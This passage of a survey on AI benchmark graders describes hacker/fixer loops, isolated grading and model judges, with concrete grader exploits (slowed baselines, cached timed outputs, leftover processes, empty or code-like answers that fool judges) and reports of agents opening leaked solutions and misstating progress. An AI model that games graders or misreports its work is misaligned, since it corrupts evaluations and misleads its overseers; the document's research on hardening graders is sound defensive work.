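- The fixer studies a successful exploit and changes a copy of the grader to block it. It can also decide that the hacker solved the task honestly, in which case nothing changes.
- The solver tries to do the task honestly under the new grader. If it fails, the loop discards the change and gives the fixer a record of the failure.

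The hacker then attacks the repaired grader for up to ten rounds. Two additions help the hacker find more exploits. It can read the grader's code, although the agents graded later cannot. And when tasks share grading software, a repair made for one is available to the others.

Reading the code helped the hacker find an exploit on a KernelBench problem. The speedup is a ratio, so the hacker raised it to a reported 93,862× by making the PyTorch version slower. A stronger model without the code did not find this exploit in 49 attempts. Running the kernel and the PyTorch version in separate processes keeps the kernel from interfering with the PyTorch version.

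The researchers ran the loop on KernelBench's 100 simplest problems, using Gemini 3 Flash as both hacker and fixer. They tested the repaired grader on only one problem, matrix multiplication, since all 100 share the same grader. They collected 15 exploits from public reports and had the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro carry them out in 133 attacks. 62% of the attacks succeeded before the repairs and none did afterwards. When the same model attacked without hints, its success rate fell from 76% to zero, and Claude Opus 4.7's fell from 61% to zero.

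Despite those zeros, the loop failed here. In the final round, the repaired grader stopped every attack but also rejected every honest solution from both test models. To save time on KernelBench, the researchers had used a fixed reference solution in place of a solver. That solution never called `load_inline`, the standard PyTorch function for adding custom kernel code, which the task instructions recommend. It therefore still passed when the fixer blocked the function along with the exploits.

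The fixer noticed this once, while testing its own work in round 11, and narrowed the restriction. Two rounds later, it brought the old restriction back from the shared repairs. After the loop ended, the researchers showed the fixer an honest solution that failed and told it to relax the grader as little as possible. Honest solutions then passed 98% of the time for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 92% for Claude Opus 4.7, and the attacks still failed. The fall from 62% to zero applies to this corrected version. A solver that wrote fresh solutions would probably have caught the mistake immediately.

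The results on Terminal-Bench were weaker. The researchers ran the full loop on 77 tasks, with a model as the solver. After the repairs, the success rate of known exploits, all devised by people, fell from 50% to 39%, and that of attacks without hints fell from 39% to 17%. The pass rate for honest solutions also fell, from 76% to 65%. On one task, the fixer added a test of intermediate results that rejected a legitimate variation on the expected method.

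The gap between the two benchmarks makes sense because KernelBench has one grader, so every repair helps all its problems, while each Terminal-Bench task has its own. Some Terminal-Bench tasks may also be impossible to repair by changing the grader alone. One asks the agent to overwrite a file several times so that nobody can recover it, but from inside the container the result looks exactly like ordinary deletion. The most successful of the known exploits, which left a program running to interfere once grading began, still worked 73% of the time. The obvious way to prevent that exploit is to run the grader in a separate environment.

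### Grading in a separate workspace

Some of the same researchers took that step in October 2026. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) move grading into a new, isolated workspace before the loop begins. They run the reference solution, see which files it changes, and list the files the grader needs. Only those files pass from the agent's workspace to the grader's. During the loop, the fixer can shorten the list as well as improve the tests.

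They also counted the earlier audit's results again and found 409 hackable tasks out of 1,860. The total is smaller than before because it leaves out 108 tasks that appear in more than one benchmark. The increase in hackable tasks comes entirely from the Terminal-Bench family, where the count rose from 85 to 171. The share of hackable tasks in these benchmarks is evidently less certain than a single percentage suggests.

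The table gives Claude Opus 5's success rate per attempt on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks. A weaker model, GPT-5.6-Luna, had done the repairs.

| State of the grader | Honest solutions | Attacks without hints | Attacks with known exploits | Attacks by a model that can read the grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| Separate workspace only | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
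| Repairs only | 91.2% | 33.3% | 82.0% | 92.8% |
| Both | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |

Separation was the most effective defence against the known exploits, nearly all of which hijack the software that runs the tests. It did little against a model that could read the grader, because such a model can write files that pass the tests without doing the work. Closing those gaps required repairing the tests. Combining separation with test repairs worked better than either alone against every kind of attack.

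Repairing the grader gradually also helped. After the full loop, attacks by a model that could read the grader succeeded 63.1% of the time. They succeeded 83.3% of the time when the fixer instead saw up to 15 attacks at once and made a single repair under the same safeguards. The whole process cost about $1.45 per task in recorded model fees.

Honest solutions lost only about two points, compared with eleven in the June version. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues put each repair through three checks: a review of whether it changes the task, a replay of known honest solutions, and an attempt by a new solver. Without these checks, the honest pass rate fell to 71.2%. On a task to build an image classifier, the new solver exposed a problem that the replay had missed. All 11 stored solutions passed under the repaired grader, but the new solver's solution failed because it used a file that was no longer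 on the list. The fixer put the file back and kept the rest of the repair.

Isolating the grader is harder in KernelBench because it must run the agent's kernel to time it. The researchers therefore moved the timing outside the process that runs the kernel. The hacker could still cheat on one problem, which asks for the average of a large set of numbers. It first overwrote the stored reference answers, then read them, and then altered the reference program. The fixer blocked these attacks by limiting the kernel's permissions and the files it could access.

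The hacker next returned correct answers while the grader was checking them and zeros while it was timing. The fixer then made the grader check every timed answer. Every timed run still had the same input, so the hacker calculated the answer once and reused it. The fixer's last repair gave each run a new input. The next three attacks failed, and the loop labelled the grader "robust".

*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, November 2026) built the same kind of protection into a new benchmark from the start. The benchmark has 69 programming tasks, each a chain of 5 to 15 steps on the same code. After every step, a separate container grades a copy of the agent's work. The grader stops anything the agent left running, rebuilds the program from its source code, and runs it under an account that cannot write the score or read the expected answers. If the program fails to build or some tests do not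 run, the step gets zero.

During development, the team attacked its own graders and added a check for each attack that worked. In one task, the agent had to speed up encryption code. An early version of the grader accepted a program that stored its outputs and reused them, which made one function 194× faster, compared with 38× for the reference solution. The grader now changes the input on every timed call, as in the KernelBench repair. In another task, an agent could silence warnings about outdated code by changing a setting. That task's grader now collects the warnings inside the running program, where the setting has no effect.

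Other safeguards address tests that check too little, the weakness found throughout the SWE-bench audits. Each step includes tests that the previous step's code fails, so an agent cannot pass by leaving its work unchanged. Some graders use altered versions of public tests, whose answers an agent cannot have memorised. Every step also has a reference solution. Zeng, Liu and Lin acknowledge that some graders may still miss faults or reject good work.

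### What a failed attack proves

The October results show that a grader can still have flaws after an attack on it fails. The loop's own hacker could read the grader, and each repair blocked an exploit that it had found. Yet when Claude Opus 5 could read the repaired graders too, it succeeded in 63.1% of its attempts on Terminal-Bench and 81.1% on the 53 KernelBench problems. On KernelBench, the same model failed every time when it could not read them. The repaired graders still had flaws that attackers without access to the code had not found.

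How much this matters depends on what an agent can learn about its grader. The agent usually cannot read the grader's code during an ordinary run, but many benchmarks publish their graders, so a model may have seen them in training or find them online.

The June result has narrower limits. Zero successes in 133 attempts is statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2%, and zero in 49 with a rate of up to about 6%. These bounds hold only for similar attackers on a single problem, and the 133 attempts used only 15 strategies. Zhong and colleagues also counted an attack as successful only if it reported a speedup of at least 12×. They chose this threshold to exclude some arguably legitimate kernels, but it would also exclude a false speedup of 5×.

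The results also may not hold when such a grader is used in training. The researchers generated the attacks once and scored the same submissions against every version of the grader, which is a fair test of an attacker that gets no feedback. A model in training gets feedback after every attempt, as the Qwen agents did, and can keep adjusting until something works.

Zhong and colleagues argue that an attacking model from the same generation as the agent will tend to find the same exploits. If so, a failed attack is decent evidence that today's agents won't find an exploit either, though the attack should be repeated with each new generation. The evidence is better when the attacker is stronger than the agent, can read the grader and learns from failed attempts. A successful attack is much easier to interpret because it proves that the grader has a flaw.

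### Tasks that can be gamed and tasks that agents do game

BenchJack could pass almost every task on SWE-bench Verified without doing the work. In CAISI's logs for the same benchmark, Hamin and Edelman found successful gaming in at least 0.2% of attempts. Both figures can be right because BenchJack was told to break the grader and could study its code, while the agents in CAISI's logs were told to fix bugs. The audits behind *Terminal Wrench* also told models to cheat. Even then, Claude Opus 4.6 solved the task honestly in 1,027 of its 2,462 attempts, compared with 38 of 2,163 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

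Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, measured what agents do without such instructions. To each of 89 Terminal-Bench tasks they added a folder called "admin", as if left there by accident, containing the reference solution, the tests and a note explaining what they were. Software recorded every time an agent opened the files, so the count does not rely on a model judge. Five agents did each task under five sets of instructions. The table shows four of these sets and, for each, the share of runs in which the agent opened at least one of the files.

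| Agent | No warning | Told to avoid unintended solutions | Told not to open solutions or tests | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 1.1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

A general warning roughly halved the rate for four of the agents, and a specific prohibition nearly eliminated it. Evaluators can give a specific prohibition only when they already know about the leak, so Roth and colleagues consider the general warning the most realistic condition. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the files more often after the general warning. One of its transcripts includes reasoning about whether using the solution would be an exploit, which ends with the conclusion that it was legitimate problem-solving.

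The first column could overstate how often agents cheated, because the note did not tell them to stay out of the folder and an agent could open a file without copying the answer. In one run, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, said so in its final report and offered to redo the task without them. The column could also understate cheating, because the software would have missed any other shortcut. Agents opened the files more often on harder tasks, which fits Thaman's results. In runs with the general warning, half of the first openings came in the first quarter of the run, so many agents seem to have found the folder while looking around rather than after failing to solve the task.

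How often a model games its grader depends as much on the kind of opportunity as on the model, so no single rate describes its tendency to do so. Roth and colleagues ran four of the five models on two other tests of reward hacking. On ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the instructions and only a shortcut can pass, the models took the shortcut in 78% to 100% of tasks. On EvilGenie, they took shortcuts in at most 2%. Of the four, GLM-5.2 opened the planted files most often but took the fewest shortcuts on ImpossibleBench.

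The rate at which agents game a benchmark unprompted is more useful to an evaluator, because it shows how far the reported scores may be off. *Terminal Wrench* and BenchJack matter more to a developer who plans to train on the tasks, because training can make a rare shortcut common.

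## Gaia2: exact checks combined with a model judge

Isolation protects a grader from tampering but does not help it judge whether an email's content is right. Many wordings are equally good, so no test can simply compare the text with an answer key. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from Meta whose verifier uses code to check whatever has a single right value and a model judge to assess the rest.

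Gaia2 tests agents as personal assistants on a simulated phone with 12 apps, including email, calendar, contacts, shopping and taxis. People wrote 800 of its 1,120 tasks. The other 320 are versions of these with random errors and distractions added, or with other agents in charge of the apps. One task is to add a year to the age of every contact aged 24 or younger. Another is to ask colleagues who is ordering a cab, and to order one if nobody answers within three minutes. The phone's clock keeps running while the agent thinks, and new messages can arrive in the meantime.

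### How the verifier matches actions

The verifier grades actions that change something, such as sending, booking or deleting. For each task, annotators record the smallest set of these actions that solves it, and which of them depend on others. The verifier ignores actions that only read information, such as searching the inbox, so an agent can explore freely.

Suppose a user asks an agent to email Ana the agenda for Friday's meeting and then book the meeting for 3 p.m. The reference has three actions: send the email, create the calendar event and tell the user that both are done. The verifier then works as follows:

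1. It counts the agent's actions by tool. The agent must have sent one email, created one event and sent the user one message. A second email fails the attempt immediately.
2. It takes the reference actions in order of dependence and looks for an action by the agent that used the same tool and has not already been matched.
3. Code compares the details that must be exact, such as Ana's address and the time of the meeting. A meeting at 3:30 fails.
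4. The model judge compares the free text, such as the body of the email. It sees the user's request, both versions of the text and guidelines for that tool, which for emails include checking the signature.
5. Code checks the order. The user wanted the email sent first, so booking the meeting first fails. If the two actions were independent, either order would pass.
6. If the task sets a delay, code checks that the agent acted no more than 5 seconds early or 25 seconds late.

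The attempt passes only if every reference action has a match. When a task has several turns, the verifier can run after each one and stop the simulation at the first failure.

The time limits put models that think for a long time at a disadvantage. OpenAI's GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, passed none of the tasks in the category that tests timing, but passed 34.4% when the researchers stopped the clock while it was thinking.

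Other benchmarks, including τ-bench, compare the final state of the environment with the expected one. Checking each action also catches an agent that books a meeting in the wrong place and then corrects it, which could matter for safety. But the verifier assumes that only one set of actions is right. If the reference action is to send a message through the Chats app and the agent uses the Messages app, the agent fails even if the same person receives the same words. Annotators therefore have to write tasks that leave little room for choice.

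### An agent that answered in code

Froger and colleagues also used the verifier as a reward in training. On search tasks, the agent learned to fill its replies with increasingly complex code-like strings. In the published example, it had to find the contact with the most events in the user's calendar. The judge accepted a reply in which the agent said it had found the answer, then wrote a long series of nested conditional commands without naming anyone.

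Search tasks were especially vulnerable to gaming because they require only one graded action, the message containing the answer. The exact checks had almost nothing to compare, so the reward depended on the judge.

The researchers added a check of the text's style that is the same for every task. They found that it stopped this exploit and prevented further reward hacking in later training runs, although they give no rates. But a model judge also performs the style check, so an agent might find text that passes both checks. The original judge also still has to catch wrong answers that are fluently written, because the style check would not reject them.

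### Testing the verifier

Froger and colleagues tested the verifier on reference solutions they had altered, knowing whether each altered solution was still correct. In the example with Ana, the verifier should accept a solution that rewords the email without changing its meaning and reject one that moves the meeting to Saturday. Unlike the incomplete solutions used to test *TerminalWorld*, these altered solutions can reveal both false positives and false negatives.

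Such tests are quick to repeat whenever someone changes the verifier. The researchers acknowledge that the tests catch only the errors someone has thought of, and that the altered solutions may not resemble what agents do. The tests would probably miss a reply full of nested commands, for example.

The researchers therefore also hand-labelled 450 real attempts by agents built on various models. They compared the verifier with a model judge alone, which received all the agent's actions and all the criteria in one prompt.

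| Verifier | Model used as judge | Agreement | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| Exact checks and judge | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Exact checks and judge | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Exact checks and judge | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.89 |

Precision is the share of accepted attempts that were right, and recall is the share of right attempts that were accepted. The figures imply that about 140 of the 450 attempts were right. Of the 310 wrong ones, the judge alone accepted roughly 100 and the full verifier accepted one or two. Both used the same model, so the improvement came from using code to check whatever it could and asking the judge narrower questions.

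The labels record the verdict the verifier was supposed to give, so rejecting an agent for using the wrong messaging app may count as correct even if the user would have been satisfied. The figures also don't indicate how the verifier would perform against an agent trained to exploit it.

### Answers with no content

Judges that agree well with people on ordinary answers can still accept nonsense. Zhao, Liu and colleagues discovered this when a training run collapsed (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025). The model's answers had shrunk to a few words, such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept marking them correct even though it had the right answer to compare them with.

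The researchers then tried ten such answers on a range of judges and five sets of questions, and the results varied widely. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted a blank space as the answer for 57.7% of problems in the MATH set, but for none in a set covering many subjects. GPT-4o accepted "Let's solve this problem step by step." for 53.6% of grade-school arithmetic problems. Qwen2.5-72B accepted the ten answers 66.8% of the time on average, yet its agreement with people on ordinary answers was 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

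Zhao and colleagues tested three defences:

- **Training the judge on truncated answers.** This repair, described earlier, nearly eliminated the problem. It did not harm ordinary grading: after training on 20,000 truncated solutions and 160,000 existing examples, a 7-billion-parameter judge still agreed with people at 0.90.
- **Hiding the question.** When Qwen2.5-72B saw only the response and the reference answer, its false-positive rate on arithmetic fell from 87.6% to zero. On open-ended questions, which a judge often needs to see, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%.
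- **Asking for reasoning and taking a majority vote of five.** This lowered the average rate for Qwen2.5-72B from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised it for the 7-billion-parameter version from 12.6% to 40.4%.

A judge may have many such flaws, and training will not necessarily find the worst one first. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predict which flaw a model will exploit from a quantity they call exposure:

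exposure = responses per training step × share that use the pattern × share of those that the judge accepts.

With 256 responses per step, a pattern that appears in 2% of them and fools the judge 60% of the time earns about 3.1 rewards per step. A pattern that fools the judge 90% of the time but appears in only 0.5% of responses earns about 1.2. The model should learn the more common pattern first, even though it fools the judge less reliably.

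Lyu and colleagues tested this by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems against seven judges. The model learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. It used the pattern with the highest exposure first in all 12 of those runs, but used the pattern the judge accepted most often first in only six. One judge was more accurate on ordinary answers than the model it was built from, but the trained model exploited it more often.

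In four further runs, the researchers simulated a patch by adding a rule against one pattern, and each time the model learned to exploit another. Exposure correctly predicted the replacement in three of the four. In several other runs, a second pattern overtook the first without any patch, usually because the judge accepted it more often. Gaia2's style check is broader than a rule against one pattern, but an agent could still switch to something the check allows.

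The researchers had to plant the patterns by fine-tuning, because the model almost never produced them naturally. Only 19 of 174,760 responses from the original model fit any of the 14 patterns, and a model without planted patterns exploited nothing in 300 steps. A flaw in a judge may therefore do no harm in training until a model happens to produce answers that exploit it often enough.

Other researchers plant the flaw in the judge. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a testbed for this and an automated detector that examines responses from training. In one study surveyed by Gupta and Joshi, models exploited six of eight planted biases, after 68 to 478 steps. An auditing agent that had no information about the judge flagged all six affected runs.

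### Answers that are partly right

Most wrong answers that a judge accepts are less obviously wrong than a blank space. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, with a judge that marked each answer against a rubric. Some runs used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and others a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, the researchers counted the criteria that the judge had newly credited but a panel of three leading models unanimously rejected.

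During training, the share of wrongly credited criteria on medical questions rose from 39% to 65% with the weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger one. Both judges wrongly gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied something without stating it, or was merely on the right topic. In the earlier example, a judge might approve an email to Ana that left out one agenda item.

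A stronger judge does not make up for an incomplete rubric. Gupta and Joshi found that even when GPT-OSS-120B was the judge during training, models grading without a rubric preferred the original model's answers to the trained model's on 78.4% of prompts. The rubrics mostly rewarded answers for what they included, and the trained model's answers became more complete but less accurate and less concise.

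### Judges swayed by the agent's own account

A judge that reads an agent's whole transcript also reads the agent's description of its own progress. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) tested how much this description affects judges. In a first experiment, two web-browsing agents built on the same model attempted 50 tasks. One was told to report problems faithfully, and the other was told to sound confident and play problems down. The agents succeeded about equally often, but two judges overestimated the confident agent's success rate by 19.6 and 22.9 percentage points.

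Instructions about tone can also change what an agent does, so the researchers ran a more controlled test. They had a language model rewrite the agent's reasoning in 800 transcripts of web tasks, leaving the actions and screenshots unchanged. In one task, the agent had to find a hotel package starting on March 30 but clicked on March 31. In the original reasoning, the agent wrote that it needed to select March 30, and the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, correctly failed the attempt. In the rewritten reasoning, the agent claimed that the site had confirmed the right date, and the same judge passed the attempt.

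The researchers tried this with nine judges. Invented progress was the most effective change, raising the false-positive rates of GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V by 20 to 30 points. Merely sounding more competent raised rates by 5 to 10 points. How well a judge performed on the original transcripts did not predict how well it resisted the rewritten ones.

Warning the judge not to trust the agent's reasoning cut the increase caused by invented progress from 27 to 18 points for GPT-4o, and from 7.5 to 3 points for o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. A rubric of key points that the agent had to complete helped less consistently. Giving judges more time to reason, or taking a vote over more judgements, partly helped.

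These defences also made judges reject more good work, with the strongest lowering recall by 10 to 20 points. Removing the agent's reasoning takes away the opportunity to mislead, but it lowered o4-mini's recall by 13 points, probably because the actions are harder to interpret without it. The researchers conclude that the defences mostly made judges stricter without making them better at telling real progress from invented. Another model wrote the misleading accounts, so the experiment measures how easily judges can be fooled, not how often agents fool them.

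Gaia2's judge sees the user's request and the text the agent sent, but not the agent's reasoning. A false account of progress in that reasoning therefore has no effect, and the agent can influence the judge only through the text being graded, as it did with the code-like replies. If the agent books the wrong date, code compares it with the correct date and the attempt fails.

### A better answer that failed

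Exact checks have the opposite weakness and can reject a solution that the rules allow. Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task on Sierra's τ²-bench this way. The model played an airline agent helping a distressed customer who wanted to change a flight. The airline's policy did not allow agents to change basic economy tickets like the customer's, so the benchmark's expected answer was a refusal. But the policy did allow customers to upgrade any ticket to a higher cabin and then change the flight. The model proposed this, which meant the customer would pay more but get the new flight, and the grader marked the attempt as a failure.

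Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* calls this solution insightful and legitimate, but notes that similar behaviour could count as reward hacking in other contexts. Anthropic's system card for the model is more critical, describing the upgrade as a way to reach an outcome that the policy was designed to prevent. It also reports a second loophole, in which the model cancelled a ticket and booked a new one. When the developers stated in the policy that it was meant to prevent every route to a change, the model stopped using the loopholes.

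Anthropic also corrected the airline tasks, fixing the loopholes and several other faults in the tasks and their grading.

| Model | Original airline tasks | Corrected airline tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 87.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% | 77.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63% | 77.9% |

Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were practically tied on the original tasks but ten points apart on the corrected ones. Anthropic advised against using the original airline section to compare models. The problems date back to the first version of the benchmark, in which 24 of the 50 airline tasks have known faults, according to Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)*. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* has since adopted corrections from Anthropic, Amazon and others.

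The flight-booking case shows a trade-off between exact checks and model judges. An agent's persuasive text cannot make an exact check accept a wrong result, but the check also rejects good solutions that its designers did not foresee. A model judge can accept such solutions, but this flexibility also makes it possible for an agent to mislead it. Even a perfect judge would have struggled with the flight-booking case, because the wording of the policy allowed something that its purpose ruled out. Gaia2 reduces the problem by specifying tasks closely enough that only one set of actions should be right. This makes exact checks more reliable, but it excludes much of the everyday work that an assistant could do well in several ways.

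## PaperBench and GDPval: model graders measured against experts

Gaia2's exact checks work because its tasks leave the agent little choice. A research paper can be reproduced, or a legal brief drafted, in many different ways, and judging the result takes experts whose time is expensive. In 2025, OpenAI published PaperBench, which covers the first kind of work, and GDPval, which covers the second. Each has a model grader, and the developers measured how well it agreed with experts.

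### PaperBench: hundreds of criteria for one paper

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) asks agents to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from a leading 2024 conference. The agent receives the paper and some clarifications from its authors, but may not use their code. It has to write code for the experiments and a script that runs all of it. When the agent stops, the evaluators copy its work to a new machine and run the script there, to distinguish results the code produces from results the agent left in a file.

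Each rubric took several weeks to write, with help from one of the paper's original authors. The rubric is a tree that starts with reproducing the paper's main contributions and branches into individual contributions, then experiments, then details. The branching stops when an expert who knows the paper could check an item in less than 15 minutes. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 of these final criteria, or about 416 per paper, and the agent sees none of them.

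Each final criterion is pass or fail and asks one of three things: whether the code looks correct, whether it ran, or whether its results match the paper's. Every item above them gets the weighted average of the items directly below it:

score = sum of (weight × score of each item below) / sum of weights.

Suppose a paper has a main experiment with weight 3 and a follow-up with weight 1, where the weights reflect importance, not difficulty. The main experiment has three criteria: the code is correct (weight 1), it ran (weight 1) and the results match (weight 2). An agent that meets only the first two gets (1 + 1 + 0)/4, or 50%, for the main experiment. If it skips the follow-up, its final score is (3 × 50% + 1 × 0%)/4, or 37.5%.

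Partial credit lets researchers compare agents that are far from finishing, but it also lets an agent score 37.5% without reproducing any results. The best agent in the main experiment, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 21.0%. On three of the papers, machine learning PhDs and PhD students scored 41.4% after 48 hours, counting the best of three attempts, while OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6%.

The agent can read in the published paper which numbers its results should match, and the judge does not see the source code when it grades those results. A program that just printed the expected numbers might therefore earn those points. The judge does see the code when it grades the other two kinds of criteria, so one fix would be to award points for a result only if the code that produced it also passes.

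### Testing the judge

Grading one attempt by hand took tens of hours, so Starace and colleagues built a model judge. For each criterion, the judge receives the paper, the whole rubric and the ten files that seem most relevant, and marks the work as pass or fail.

PaperBench tested its model judge on JudgeEval, a separate set of partial reproductions of five papers. Some were written from scratch, and others were altered versions of the original authors' code. People graded every criterion, and the researchers compared several judges' grades with theirs.

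| Model used as judge | Precision | Recall | F1 | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 | $0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.59 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.73 | $120 |
| o1-mini | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.78 | $72 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 | $66 |
| o1 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 | $830 |

F1 combines precision and recall into one number. PaperBench uses o3-mini as its grader because it was nearly as good as o1 at a twelfth of the price. A cheaper version of the benchmark grades only the code, without running it, and costs about $10 per paper. Its scores correlate only weakly with those from the full benchmark (0.48 for o1).

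The o3-mini judge was wrong on about one criterion in six. Wrong passes and wrong failures partly cancel out over hundreds of criteria, so the final scores are off by less than a sixth. A consistent tendency to be lenient or harsh would still bias the scores.

The same judge can have very different error rates on different work. Calculating a false-positive rate from precision and recall requires knowing what share of the criteria the test submissions met. If they met half, the o3-mini judge wrongly passed about 17% of the unmet criteria. It must have been much more reliable on weak agents' work in the benchmark itself. The agent built on o3-mini scored 2.6% in total, so the judge can hardly have passed more than about 3% of what that agent failed to do. Missing code is easy to mark as a failure, and a submission without the required script automatically gets zero for running and for results.

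Starace and colleagues say their judge is less accurate than an expert and can give different verdicts on the same work. They also call for testing the judge on submissions designed to fool it, which JudgeEval does not include.

### GDPval: professionals compare finished work

In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), experts compared whole pieces of work instead of checking criteria. The benchmark has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy, and 220 of the tasks are public. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, such as a legal brief, an engineering blueprint or a nursing care plan. A task takes an expert about seven hours on average.

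Another professional from the same occupation grades an attempt by reading the request and any reference files, then ranking two or more unlabelled deliverables, one of which is by the professional who wrote the task. A comparison takes over an hour. On the public tasks, the graders rated 47.6% of the deliverables from the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional's.

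The comparisons were not perfectly blind. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name, so graders may have guessed which work came from an AI.

OpenAI also trained an automated grader, based on GPT-5, to predict which deliverable an expert would prefer. To measure its agreement with experts, Patwardhan and colleagues coded each verdict as 1 if the AI's work was better, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the human's work was better:

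agreement = average of 1 − |expert's verdict − grader's verdict|.

Opposite verdicts count as 0, and a tie paired with a win or a loss counts as 0.5. The grader agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, compared with 70.8% agreement between experts.

The five-point gap is larger than it looks, because a grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50%. Experts agreed with each other 20.8 points above that baseline, and the grader agreed with them 15.7 points above it, about three quarters as much. Agreement is also easy when one side is clearly worse. GPT-4o's work beat the professional's only 12.5% of the time, so a program that always chose the human's work would agree with experts on most of those comparisons. Agreement among experts, and between the grader and experts, was highest for the weakest models. The grader is least reliable on close calls between strong agents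 and professionals, which are the comparisons that matter most now.

The grader also agreed less with experts about the work of capable OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to earlier evidence that models often favour their own answers. To reduce this bias, Wang et al. (2026) built judges for *ProfBench*, a benchmark whose rubrics require professional knowledge. These judges cost a hundredth to a thousandth of the usual amount.

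The GDPval grader also has practical limits. It has no internet access, can run only Python, displays some fonts incorrectly and processes sounds other than speech poorly. OpenAI marked 12 of the 220 public tasks as ungradable for such reasons and left them out of the agreement figures. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) describes the grader as "not yet as reliable as expert graders" and says OpenAI does not use it to replace them. The paper offers the grader as a cheaper proxy but still recommends comparison by experts.

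### Versions graded only by models

The evaluation company Artificial Analysis has since run GDPval's public tasks without any experts. It began with a single judge, Gemini 3 Pro, and released a second version of its benchmark in June 2026, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*. The current version, 2.1, compares agents' deliverables with each other, not with a professional's. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* says that one of three models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Claude Opus 5, judges each comparison without seeing the agents' names.

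The verdicts become Elo ratings, like those of chess players. On the usual Elo scale, the chance that agent A beats agent B is

1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating)/400)).

On the November 2026 leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, Claude Opus 5.5 has 1866 points, Meta's Muse Wonder Full has 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro has 1856, each with a margin of error of about 26 points. A model with a nine-point lead wins about 51% of comparisons, so the three are effectively tied.

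The margins reflect how much the ratings might change with a different sample of comparisons. They do not account for any difference between the judges' preferences and those of professionals. Using judges from three companies dilutes each judge's bias toward its own family of models, but all three may share other biases, such as favoring longer reports. The ratings also do not show whether any agent's work is as good as a professional's, which is what GDPval was originally meant to measure.

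*BRIDGE* (2026), a study that predicts how long tasks take people, used Gemini 3 Pro to score each GDPval deliverable from 1 to 5 and counted a score of 4 or more as a success. Gemini had no professional's work to compare the deliverables with, so the paper calls the scores at best a proxy for experts' preferences.

Experts can also reveal what a rubric leaves out. Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark of 120 legal tasks with the legal-software company Harvey. In Harvey's studies, experts choosing between two thorough answers often based their choice on hallucinations (facts or sources the model had made up), which the rubric had not captured. In the new version, one model lists suspected hallucinations and a second re-examines each one. A deliverable with a serious hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every criterion. The check covers only claims about the supplied documents, so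 it would miss a misstatement of case law.

### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement can mislead because two graders who both pass most work will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Suppose two graders each pass 80% of attempts and agree on 85%. If their verdicts were unrelated, they would both pass 64% of attempts and both fail 4%, so they would agree on 68% by chance. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.53. If each grader passed half the attempts, the same 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70.

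*LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of open-ended legal tasks, reports both raw agreement and kappa. Three legal experts and a model judge graded answers to 50 tasks. On average, the judge agreed with an expert on 79.4% of rubric items, with a kappa of 0.589. This kappa is higher than the one in the example above, even though raw agreement is lower, because chance alone would have produced agreement on only about half of the items. Patwardhan and colleagues did not use kappa, which they considered a poor fit for verdicts that include ties, although weighted forms of kappa can handle them.

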